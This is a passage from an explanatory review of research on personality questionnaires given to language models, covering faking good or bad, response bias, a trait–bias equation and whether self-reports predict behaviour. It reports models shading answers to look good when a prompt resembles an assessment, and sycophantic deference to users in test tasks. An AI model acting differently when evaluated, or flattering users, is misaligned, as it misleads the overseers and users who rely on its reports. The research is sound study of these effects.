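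Most models lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores in the fake-good conditions, especially in the job application. Most raised them in the fake-bad job condition, which involved a hard-nosed management job, while the fake-bad legal condition had mixed effects. Psychopathy changed less consistently, partly because several models started close to zero and could hardly go lower. The models seem to give whatever answers the situation rewards, although they shifted more consistently towards good behaviour. This bears on how to explain Salecha and colleagues' results, because if models simply gave nicer answers whenever they recognized an assessment, the management job should have lowered the dark trait scores too.

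Popa and colleagues then made the fake-bad instructions explicit. In the job condition, most models' Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose by more than 70 percentage points, so inability to give darker answers does not explain the weak effects of the earlier prompts. But the researchers had instructed the models to "project a ruthless strategic profile", which is close to a description of Machiavellianism, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. In the legal condition, they asked for signs of severe mental impairment rather than a dark personality, which may be why the effects were smaller. In some of the explicit conditions, 37–61% of GPT-4.1's answers were also missing, probably because its safety measures blocked them.

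*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) reports a similar experiment with the Big Five. The researchers asked nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families to answer as each of 50 invented personas, either honestly or so as to make a really good impression. With ordinary ratings, scores moved significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The changes were about as large as those seen in people asked to fake good. Larger models did not consistently shift more or less than smaller ones.

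The researchers also tried a format that makes flattering answers harder to give. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, and the model had to indicate which one described the persona better and by how much. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant. However, the scores generally matched the personas' intended traits somewhat less closely, although most correlations remained at 0.50 or above. This may be partly because the researchers collected 30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings.

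These two experiments show that current models can adjust their answers to make an impression when a prompt asks for it or hints at it. They don't show how much models do this in an ordinary personality test, with no job or court case in the prompt. Lie scales, which ask about small faults that nearly everyone has, should in principle reveal this. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* reports high lie scores for GPT-4o, but some real samples have scored higher. A model's lie score is also hard to interpret. A person who denies ever having taken something that belonged to someone else is probably lying, but the same denial may be the most accurate answer a chatbot can give.

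### What could produce the shift?

Flattering answers could come from pretraining, because models learn from a vast amount of writing in which people present themselves well to employers, doctors and strangers. They could also come from preference training, the part of post-training that rewards replies human raters like. In the Stanford HAI interview, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, says he suspects that both contribute. He adds that nobody rewarded the models for answering personality surveys this way, so the habit must have carried over from other situations.

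Companies train their assistants differently, so preference training could explain why models that were similarly good at recognising a test shifted their answers by different amounts. Some indirect evidence supports this. In tests by Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, post-trained models gave more favourable profiles than their base versions. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their post-trained versions, and scores on socially approved traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. When they instead measured the probability each model assigned to replies expressing the same traits and values in everyday conversations, scores rose in seven comparisons and fell in five. Post-training therefore seems to have made questionnaire answers more flattering without a matching change in ordinary replies. But neither experiment varied the number of items in a prompt or separated preference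 training from the rest of post-training.

Researchers could separate these causes by running the batch experiment on copies of one model saved after each stage of training. If the shift appears in the base model, pretraining is enough to produce it. If it appears only after preference training, the raters' preferences are the likely source. But base models often answer incoherently, so one might show no shift just because it wasn't responding to the items properly.

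Other experiments could test whether recognition matters at all. O'Malley suggests surrounding the items with neutral filler of the same length, or keeping the length fixed and changing only whether the prompt reveals the purpose of the questions. Researchers could also show the model all 20 items but ask it to answer just one, which would remove the influence of its earlier answers. They could also add the promise of privacy that Popa and colleagues used as a baseline. If models give flattering answers because the prompt looks like an evaluation, telling them that nobody will judge the answers should reduce the shift in a batch of 20. If the batch only makes it clearer that the prompt calls for a self-description, the promise should make little difference.

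## Do the scores measure a trait or a habit of answering?

A model can score 4.2 for extraversion on every run because its answers consistently describe an outgoing character, or because it tends to pick high numbers whatever the item is about. Serapio-García and colleagues made the best-known case that some models' scores reflect the traits. Meyer and colleagues later found that most of the difference between models on a Big Five inventory comes from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale. Both findings can be true, because Serapio-García and colleagues examined how one model's answers change with the character in the prompt, while Meyer and colleagues compared the default answers of different models.

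### The case for measurement

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families and collected 523,750 answers from each. They treated each of the 1,250 prompt versions as a respondent, then checked whether scores on the IPIP-NEO-300 and the much shorter Big Five Inventory correlated more strongly for the same trait than for different traits.

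Large post-trained models scored well on internal consistency. The measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for Flan-PaLM 62B, a post-trained model from Google, while the base version's alphas ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. The next table gives the correlations between the two inventories for five of the models. The last column is the first figure minus the second.

| Model | Same trait in both inventories | Average gap to the correlations between different traits | Different traits |
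|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| PaLM 62B (base) | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.29 |

The researchers required a gap of at least 0.40, which Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o reached and GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly did not. But the last column shows that even in the best models, different traits correlated at about 0.4, ignoring the sign, while in people the five traits are only weakly related. A model that makes some characters pleasant in every way and others unpleasant in every way would produce this pattern.

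Personality scores also correlated with scores on other questionnaires much as they do in people. For Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and at 0.73 with valuing conformity.

The strongest point in favour of these results is that the IPIP-NEO is nearly balanced, with 40–60% of each trait's items reverse-keyed. A model that chose high numbers regardless of content would give inconsistent answers on about half the items, and its alpha would be near zero or negative. Alphas above 0.90 on this inventory therefore mean that the answers depended on the items' content.

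*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, claims reliable and valid measurement only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The items were all in English, and every prompt contained a short biography that the model had to match. Both inventories also used the same variations in wording, so a wording that made the model's characters sound more outgoing would have done so in both, raising the correlation between them.

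Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli object to the whole approach, comparing it to having one person take a test many times while playing different characters, then using the results to call the test reliable. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn about the model's default profile, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether a model can play different characters consistently.

### Wording, structure and order

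*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 chat models without any biography. It used three prompts from earlier studies. One had lettered options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", another numbered options from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and the third just asked for a number from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree). It also ran each prompt with the scale reversed, which makes little difference to people's scores. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) had already proposed this kind of stability, which it called option-order symmetry, as a minimum requirement for using such tests on models.

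ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts. For the Llama 2 models, the number ranged from 19 to 26.

The averages in the paper's appendix suggest why. With the lettered options reversed, ChatGPT averaged 4.02 on both extraversion and neuroticism, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the 60 items for each trait. Fifty-nine 4s and one 5 would give those figures. Normal scoring turns a 4 on a reverse-keyed item into a 2, so these are probably raw answers. If so, ChatGPT chose the same option for calm and anxious statements, and the 29 significant differences measure changes in the raw answers. Correctly scored traits may have changed less.

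In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured the tendency to agree with items regardless of their content. They scored the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items of the 50-item IPIP questionnaire separately and subtracted one result from the other. The average difference was close to zero among just over a million people, 0.6 points for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of people.

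They also gave the same three models the 60-item BFI-2 with 100 personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga every day. When people take this inventory, the items fall into five groups that match the five traits, and forward- and reverse-keyed items point in opposite directions within each group. None of the models' answers formed these groups, although GPT-4's partly separated forward-keyed items from reverse-keyed ones.

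Alpha did not reveal this. Its averages for the persona tests were between 0.70 and 0.94, which would normally count as acceptable or better. Sühr and colleagues then tested how well the inventory's intended structure fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 is the usual minimum. When they divided each trait into its three facets, people's answers scored 0.90, close to that minimum, while the models' answers scored between 0.39 and 0.61.

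It is unclear why these personas gave a worse result than those of Serapio-García and colleagues. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the much longer IPIP-NEO may be more reliable, or that the PaLM models may be better at simulating different people. The tests also differed, and a model can give matching extraversion scores on two inventories without its answers forming five clean groups.

Item order matters mainly when the model can see its earlier answers. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire, either one item at a time or as a continuing conversation. The conversation usually made answers more consistent. When the researchers changed the order of the response options, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same score on all three runs for 45% of the items without the conversation and 91% with it. But the conversation also changed the models' personality profiles,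 with the largest changes in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo.

Part of the extra consistency may come from models copying their earlier answers. The models normally chose the middle option, C, for only two or three items. When Sandhan and colleagues altered the conversation so that the model appeared to have answered C every time, the two GPT models chose C for 30–35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all of them. Gemini and Llama were also the models whose profiles changed when the researchers reordered the items, especially when the new order grouped items by trait. Sandhan and colleagues conclude that the GPT models draw partly on an intrinsic personality, but a model could also resist copying for reasons unrelated to personality.

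The problem persists in newer models. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested models of up to 671 billion parameters with the questions in 250 random orders. Larger models were more consistent, but even above 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 points. A trait score can vary less than this because it averages several items. If the changes in nine items were unrelated, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.1, but in a continuing conversation the changes may well be related.

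Tosato and colleagues also found that answers generally varied more when models reasoned before answering. Rewriting the items to suit a language model, for instance by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", did not make the answers steadier. So the instability can't come only from asking models about human experiences.

### Separating the trait from the habit

These experiments show that something other than a trait affects the answers, but most of them don't show how much. Meyer and colleagues start from a simple equation for respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*:

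$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5) and *θ* is the respondent's trait level. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional response bias *b* is positive if the respondent leans towards the high end of the scale and negative if towards the low end, and *ε* is noise.

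Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves two equations, one for the raw forward-keyed answers and one for the raw reverse-keyed answers:

$$\bar{R}_f = \theta + b \qquad\qquad \bar{R}_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

The trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Subtracting one equation from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

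$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar{R}_f - \bar{R}_r}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b} = \frac{\bar{R}_f + \bar{R}_r}{2} - m$$

Suppose a model's raw answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed extraversion items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its estimated trait is 3 + (4.2 − 3.6)/2 = 3.3, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.6)/2 − 3 = 0.9. This table compares the model with Anna and Ben, the two invented respondents who filled in the four-item extraversion scale.

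| Respondent | Raw forward mean | Raw reverse mean | Trait | Bias | Score from forward items only | Score from reverse items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Anna | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Ben | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The model looks outgoing if the questionnaire contains only forward-keyed items and shy if it contains only reverse-keyed ones. The 1.8-point gap between the two scores is twice the bias. Sühr and colleagues report gaps of 0.6 and 1.5, which correspond to biases of 0.3 and 0.75.

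For a questionnaire in which a proportion *p* of the items is reverse-keyed, the equation gives an expected score of

$$\theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

On a balanced scale, *p* is 0.5 and the bias cancels out. On the BFI-44 openness scale, where *p* is 0.2, a respondent with a trait level of 3.3 and a bias of 0.9 would score 3.3 + 0.6 × 0.9, or about 3.8.

### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

The same reasoning works for a whole group of respondents. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward-keyed items should have low raw averages on the reverse-keyed ones, and the correlation *ρ* between the two averages should be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, both averages should rise and fall together. When the trait and the bias are unrelated and noise is negligible,

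$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

The last expression is the share of the systematic differences between respondents that comes from bias.

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and to 10 proprietary ones. They sent each item in a fresh conversation and treated each model as one respondent. For comparison, they used an existing set of answers from 20,993 people. The correlations had opposite signs on every trait.

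| Trait | Correlation among models | Correlation among people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, bias accounted for (1 + 0.68)/2, or 84%, of the differences between models and (1 − 0.82)/2, or 9%, of those between people. Across the five traits, the share was 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people.

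Five of the 56 models gave the same number to all 300 items. Without these models, the correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, and the bias share, by the same formula, is still about 78–87%.

These percentages describe the differences between respondents, so they don't mean that 81–90% of a model's score is bias. The IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so a bias of 0.9 changes the final score by only 0.09. The test's scores are mostly free of this bias, but without it the models differ little. This fits Zierahn and colleagues' finding that differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in Big Five scores.

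The cause of the bias is unknown. Sühr and colleagues suspected that human raters had rewarded models for agreeing with them, but Meyer and colleagues found that some models tended to agree and others to disagree. A general training pressure to say yes should have pushed them all the same way. Each model's bias was most consistent within one inventory and less consistent between questionnaires and behavioural tasks, so a model's bias on one test may not predict its bias on another.

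### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Bias can also make a poor scale look excellent. If every item is forward-keyed, a respondent who likes high numbers gives high answers throughout, and the items move together just as they would if they measured a real trait. From the same equation, the average correlation between correctly scored items on a long scale is roughly

$$\bar r \approx \frac{\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

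With no reverse-keyed items, trait and bias both count towards consistency. With half the items reversed, only the trait does.

Meyer and colleagues define response orthogonality as the proportion of a test's items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. The concept also applies to behavioural tasks. If a task always labels the safe gamble A and the risky one B, a model that always picks B will seem to prefer risk. Swapping the labels on some trials would show whether it is choosing the risky gamble or just the letter B.

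To see how much orthogonality matters, the researchers compared the IPIP-NEO's five trait scales and 24 scales and tasks from a set of risk measures that 1,507 people had completed. Among the models, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. Scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85–0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation between items was close to zero, and on one behavioural task alpha was −0.52.

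People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but the correlation was much weaker (−0.41). Their answers remained clearly consistent on balanced scales. On one-sided scales, they were less consistent than the models' answers, which is further evidence that bias produced the models' high alphas there.

The pattern held when Meyer and colleagues showed the open models earlier items or hid them, read the answers in two different ways, and reversed the response options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95, and it was about as strong in models above the median size of 7.5 billion parameters as in those below it. Trouble with negations such as "not" doesn't explain the personality result either, because leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain them hardly changed the correlations between forward and reverse answers.

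The evidence is weaker from one task, a set of described gambles, because the labels were reversed at the same point where the gambles changed from possible gains to possible losses. People often take different risks with losses than with gains, so a respondent could switch options there because of the content.

### Larger and proprietary models

Among the open models, bias fell only slightly with size. The correlations between bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits, and none was statistically significant.

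The ten proprietary models were three versions each of Claude and GPT-5.4, two Qwen models, one Gemini model and Grok 4.2. They were less biased than the open models, and the difference was significant on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also compared the models with an average human profile, which makes the proprietary models look worse. Across the tests that allowed this comparison, the average size of the bias was 0.09 for the human profile, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones. The researchers prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers. But averaging also cancels out real biases, since people who tend to agree offset people who tend to disagree. Compared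 with individual people, the best current models don't look so strange on a personality inventory.

Across all the models, bias averaged 0.51 on the risk tests and 0.30 on the personality tests. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more about personality questionnaires, and how people answer them, than about risk tests. If so, some of the models' good results on the IPIP-NEO come from familiarity with the test.

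### Where social desirability fits

None of this rules out flattering answers, because the equation includes social desirability in the trait. A respondent who averages 4.6 on forward-keyed agreeableness items and 1.4 on reverse-keyed ones gets a trait level of 4.6 and a bias of zero, whether or not the kindness is real.

The 10–19% of differences between models that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits is an upper limit on real differences in personality, because part of it may reflect how strongly each model favours desirable answers. If post-training made every model describe itself as one point more agreeable, the differences between models would stay the same, and so would the share attributed to bias. A group of models can therefore describe themselves very favourably on average and still differ from one another mainly in directional bias.

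The 56 models clustered near the midpoint, while the nine commercial models tested by Shao and colleagues gave favourable profiles. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the 56 were small. A model whose answers don't depend on the content of the items has a trait estimate of exactly 3, however strong its bias, so part of the cluster probably consists of such models. More capable models respond to the content and can therefore also distinguish flattering answers from unflattering ones. This would explain how directional bias could weaken in better models while social desirability remained or grew.

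Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found signs that social desirability contributes to the differences between models. They gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and reduced each model's answers to one score per questionnaire. A single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in these scores, and the next explained 12.0%. The first dimension was linked to scores on tests of very different things, including empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

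Three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, then rated 300 of the items. Models at one end of the dimension tended to endorse items about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, while those at the other end tended to endorse socially desirable items. Desirability was the stronger predictor, with a standardized coefficient of −0.41, compared with 0.23 for inner life. Models from the same company could score far apart, such as GPT-5.4 at 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.34.

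A preference for high numbers alone can't explain this, because it would affect desirable and undesirable items equally. But the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely items followed the dimension, and none of them captures a general tendency to agree. Plisiecki and colleagues also built each questionnaire score from whatever made the models' answers vary together, which could include directional bias. The dimension may well combine both biases with a model's willingness to claim human experiences.

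Balanced keying addresses directional bias, but social desirability needs a different remedy, such as Okada and colleagues' paired-statement format.

### Differences between models and changes within one model

Serapio-García and colleagues found alphas above 0.90 on the IPIP-NEO, while Meyer and colleagues found almost no consistency on balanced tests. The results differ mainly because the studies defined a respondent differently.

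Suppose a model with a constant bias of 0.9 plays two characters, a calm one with a neuroticism level of 2 and an anxious one with a level of 4. On the forward-keyed items they average 2.9 and 4.9. The anxious character scores two points higher, as intended, but both scores are 0.9 too high. A bias that is the same for every character does not affect any correlation between their scores, so alpha and the agreement between two inventories can be excellent. It still distorts the averages whenever the scale is unbalanced.

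Among 56 models with no assigned character, trait levels are similar but biases range from strongly positive to strongly negative, so the biases produce most of the differences between their scores. This is a problem for studies that rank chatbots by personality, and for anyone comparing the default profiles of models from different companies on a one-sided scale. Good results from personas don't show that these comparisons are valid, because those results come from changes within one model.

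Changes in wording and item order also cause variation within a model. The equation treats a model's bias as fixed, but the ChatGPT averages in Gupta and colleagues' appendix suggest it can change with the prompt. A constant bias is fairly harmless in a study of personas, but one that changes between prompts can create differences between characters that are unrelated to their descriptions.

### How far the result extends

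Meyer and colleagues tested only default answers from post-trained models, so their percentages don't apply to personas or base models. They also set the temperature to zero, which leaves out the less likely answers that chatbot users would sometimes get. They doubt that sampling would change the result much, because the effects are so large, but they didn't test this.

Ten proprietary models are too few for a separate estimate of the bias share. The researchers reported only that forward and reverse answers were positively correlated in this group too, though more weakly than among the open models. The 81–90% figure therefore mostly describes open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the share could be much lower among the models that most people use.

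The equation leaves out other answering habits. A model that answers 3 to everything gets a trait level of 3 and a bias of zero, so it looks like an average respondent with no bias. A model that turns every mild agreement into a 5 and every mild disagreement into a 1 gets an exaggerated trait score, even with balanced keying.

Models do have stable peculiarities that aren't just a preference for high or low ratings. *Machine individuality* (2026) separates the two by having many models rate many words, for example for how moral or how exciting they are. This makes it possible to estimate what all the models agree on, how far each one leans towards high or low ratings, and how it differs on particular words. The differences on particular words made up between 4.8% and 34.0% of the variation, depending on what the models were rating, and they formed patterns that were recognizable across different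 kinds of rating. Still, rating words in a distinctive way is very different from having a personality trait such as conscientiousness.

For questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues propose an easier remedy that nobody had tried. Instead of writing new reverse-keyed items, a researcher could reverse the response scale for half of the existing ones, so that 5 means "agree" on some items and "disagree" on others. A model that tends to pick high numbers would then give contradictory answers even on a questionnaire with no reverse-keyed items. The method would catch only habits tied to an option's number or position, so it would miss a tendency to pick the word "agree".

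## Do the scores predict how a model behaves?

Big Five scores have so far been poor predictors of what language models do in behavioural tasks. Questions about the exact behaviour predict it better, but mostly when the model can still see its answers while doing the task. Some of the negative results come from samples too small to detect a weak link, and psychologists usually find only weak links between people's broad traits and their individual actions.

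### Twelve models and four tasks

After comparing base and post-trained models in *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues tested whether questionnaire scores predicted behaviour. They used 12 post-trained models, six small and six large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. Each model answered the Big Five Inventory and the self-regulation questionnaire, then did four tasks adapted from psychology.

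One task measured sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. The model read a moral dilemma with no agreed answer and replied "yes" or "no". It then saw the dilemma again with a user who took the opposite view and called it the more ethical choice. The model's score was the percentage of dilemmas on which it switched to the user's answer. This design can't separate giving way from randomness, because an undecided model might switch on a second attempt anyway.

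In the risk-taking task, a card game, the model chose how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. The researchers told it that good cards earned points and that a bad card subtracted points and ended the game. To measure implicit bias, they gave the model a list of words such as "peace" and "violence" and told it to assign each one to a social group, for example "Black" or "White". In the honesty task, the model answered a factual question, rated its confidence from 0 to 10, then saw its answer and rated its confidence again. One score measured how well the first rating matched the model's accuracy, and another measured how consistent the two ratings were.

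As in the first experiment, the researchers ran each model 27 times, varying the system prompt (general instructions placed before the task), the temperature and the random seed. For each model and behaviour, they tested whether runs with higher trait scores showed more or less of the behaviour. They took the expected directions from research on people, in which, for example, extraverts take more risks and agreeable people are more inclined to go along with others.

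About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Chance alone should make only about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the scores and the behaviour were sometimes related. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in people, so the human findings predicted the direction about as well as a coin toss. For example, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy in the large models, as expected, but with less in the small ones.

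Across all links, significant or not, the small Llama and Qwen models matched the direction found in humans 43–50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above 50%, and one such result among 12 models could be luck.

### Giving the model an agreeable persona

In their third experiment, Han and colleagues tried to change the trait directly. In some prompts, they told the model, for example, that it was "a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". They then used logistic regression to test how well the model's answers predicted whether it had received such a prompt.

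The persona was easy to detect from the questionnaire. The average coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The sycophancy coefficient varied somewhat with how the prompt introduced the persona, ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 across three versions, and the highest was statistically significant.

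Similarly, a disciplined, goal-oriented persona raised self-reported self-regulation, and raised conscientiousness even more, but did not reliably change the number of cards the model turned over.

The questionnaire was a much easier test than the behavioural one. A model that has read that it is agreeable and compassionate only has to repeat this when an item is about kindness. But the description gives it no obvious reason to abandon a moral judgement when a user disagrees, since a compassionate person might well stand firm. A fairer test would use a behaviour that follows more directly from the description, such as how gently the model replies to an angry customer.

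### Asking about the behaviour itself

Even in people, broad traits predict single actions weakly, with correlations rarely above 0.20. An extravert may leave a party early, for example. Han and colleagues' results may have been poor because the Big Five was the wrong instrument. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), from the same research group, tested this possibility in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*.

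They compared the Big Five with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it. Three things shape the intention: the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel (the "subjective norm"), and how capable they feel of doing it ("perceived behavioural control"). The questions must name the action and its circumstances. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

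Before the card game, for example, the model rated statements such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" from 1 to 7, then did the same for a gain-seeking strategy. The other tasks also had pairs of policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. Kocielnik and colleagues then measured how closely the model's behaviour fitted each policy and correlated this with its ratings.

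They tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, and varied three things. The model answered either the specific questions or the Big Five Inventory, did the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire or in a separate one, and had either an ordinary system prompt or one of 30 personas. The table gives the results without personas, using the set of specific questions that best predicted each task.

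| Task | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations | Best Big Five trait, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.03 |

Within one conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, including the weaker sets of questions. Adding implicit bias lowers the average to 0.25. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because the theory covers only deliberate behaviour. For the Big Five, 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than the four or so that chance would produce, and one of the three was in the expected direction.

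The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of 0.75 in the same conversation, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.53.

The specific questions also had an advantage because they named two contrasting policies, which could produce large swings in both the answers and the behaviour, while the Big Five items were the same every time. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test this kind of specificity. Still, the contrast between policies makes the 0.40 hard to compare with the human figure of 0.47, which mostly reflects differences between people with stronger and weaker intentions. On every task except the card game, the models' results formed two separate clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mainly shows the effect of changing the policy.

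As a check, the researchers tested whether a bigger difference in a model's answers about the two policies went with a bigger difference in its behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.46 in the card game and fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. The check doesn't suit the honesty task, because its two policies aren't opposites. The card game therefore gives the best evidence that stronger intentions went with stronger behaviour, even though its correlation in the table is the lowest of the three.

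### Priming or a stable disposition?

A model's questionnaire scores can match its later behaviour because a stable disposition affects both, or because the questions and answers are still in the conversation and prime the model to act consistently with them. Moving the task to a separate conversation removes this priming, and on the sycophancy task the correlation then disappeared.

The averages show how strong priming can be.

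| What the model answered before the task | Dilemmas on which it gave way | Cards it turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about the cautious policy (independent judgement, or avoiding losses) | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about the opposite policy (deferring, or seeking gains) | 43% | 18.9 |
| The Big Five Inventory | 17% | 13.2 |

None of the questions included an instruction to follow either policy, but after answering questions about independent judgement, the models almost never gave way to the user. Even answering the Big Five Inventory, which has no questions about moral dilemmas or card games, changed the behaviour the inventory was supposed to predict.

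When a questionnaire is used as a safety check, the model's self-report and a test of its behaviour can agree and still both be poor guides to ordinary use. Suppose a model tells a company that it exercises independent judgement, then keeps to its own view every time the company tests it in the same conversation. Customers will start new conversations without the questionnaire, and the model may defer to them on half the dilemmas.

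To estimate how much of the agreement was priming, Kocielnik and colleagues compared how far the two policies moved the answers and the behaviour, measuring both changes in standard deviations:

$$R = \frac{\text{average change in self-report}}{\text{average change in behaviour}}$$

For sycophancy, R was 0.92/7.50, or 0.12, so naming a policy changed what the models did far more than what they reported. R was 0.56 for the card game, 2.05 for honesty and 4.07 for implicit bias. Tasks with a higher R also had stronger correlations (ignoring the sign) in separate conversations. That fits the priming explanation, but four tasks would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24.

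Honesty is the best candidate for a stable disposition, since its correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. But most of the remaining correlation came from three models, which had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The paper attributes the correlation to lasting differences between models, which can't be right, because the researchers calculated each correlation within a single model.

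Taking all the tasks together, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

The negative correlation for implicit bias is good evidence that a model can endorse fairness and still sort words by stereotype, but weak evidence that good intentions make the bias worse. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the result to people whose attempts to suppress a bias backfire, but the scoring offers a simpler explanation. A model that always sorts words stereotypically will fit the "fast intuitive" policy well and the "unbiased" policy badly. If it also endorses the unbiased policy more strongly, as most assistants would, the correlation is negative even if its intentions have no effect on its behaviour. The models' bias scores were almost the same in both kinds of conversation, with a correlation of 0.98.

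Personas made some self-reports much steadier. The correlation between openness scores from two conversations, for example, rose from 0.01 to 0.61. But personas did not create a link between answers and behaviour in separate conversations in any model that had lacked one. There was little reason to expect most of the personas to do so, because they described people such as "a former Olympic discus thrower" and "a TV show set designer" without saying how these people handle risk or disagreement.

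### A questionnaire written for models

Another possible explanation is that human traits are the wrong ones to measure. Questions about going to parties don't apply to chatbots, which differ in habits such as how often they refuse requests, add disclaimers or give long answers. Contreras (2026) built a questionnaire around such habits in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

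Contreras wrote 300 items and gave each one to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items produced five traits, and the final questionnaire kept 100 items. Its internal consistency was high, with alphas of at least 0.93.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 model replies to 20 ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The next table compares these ratings with how the tested models described themselves.

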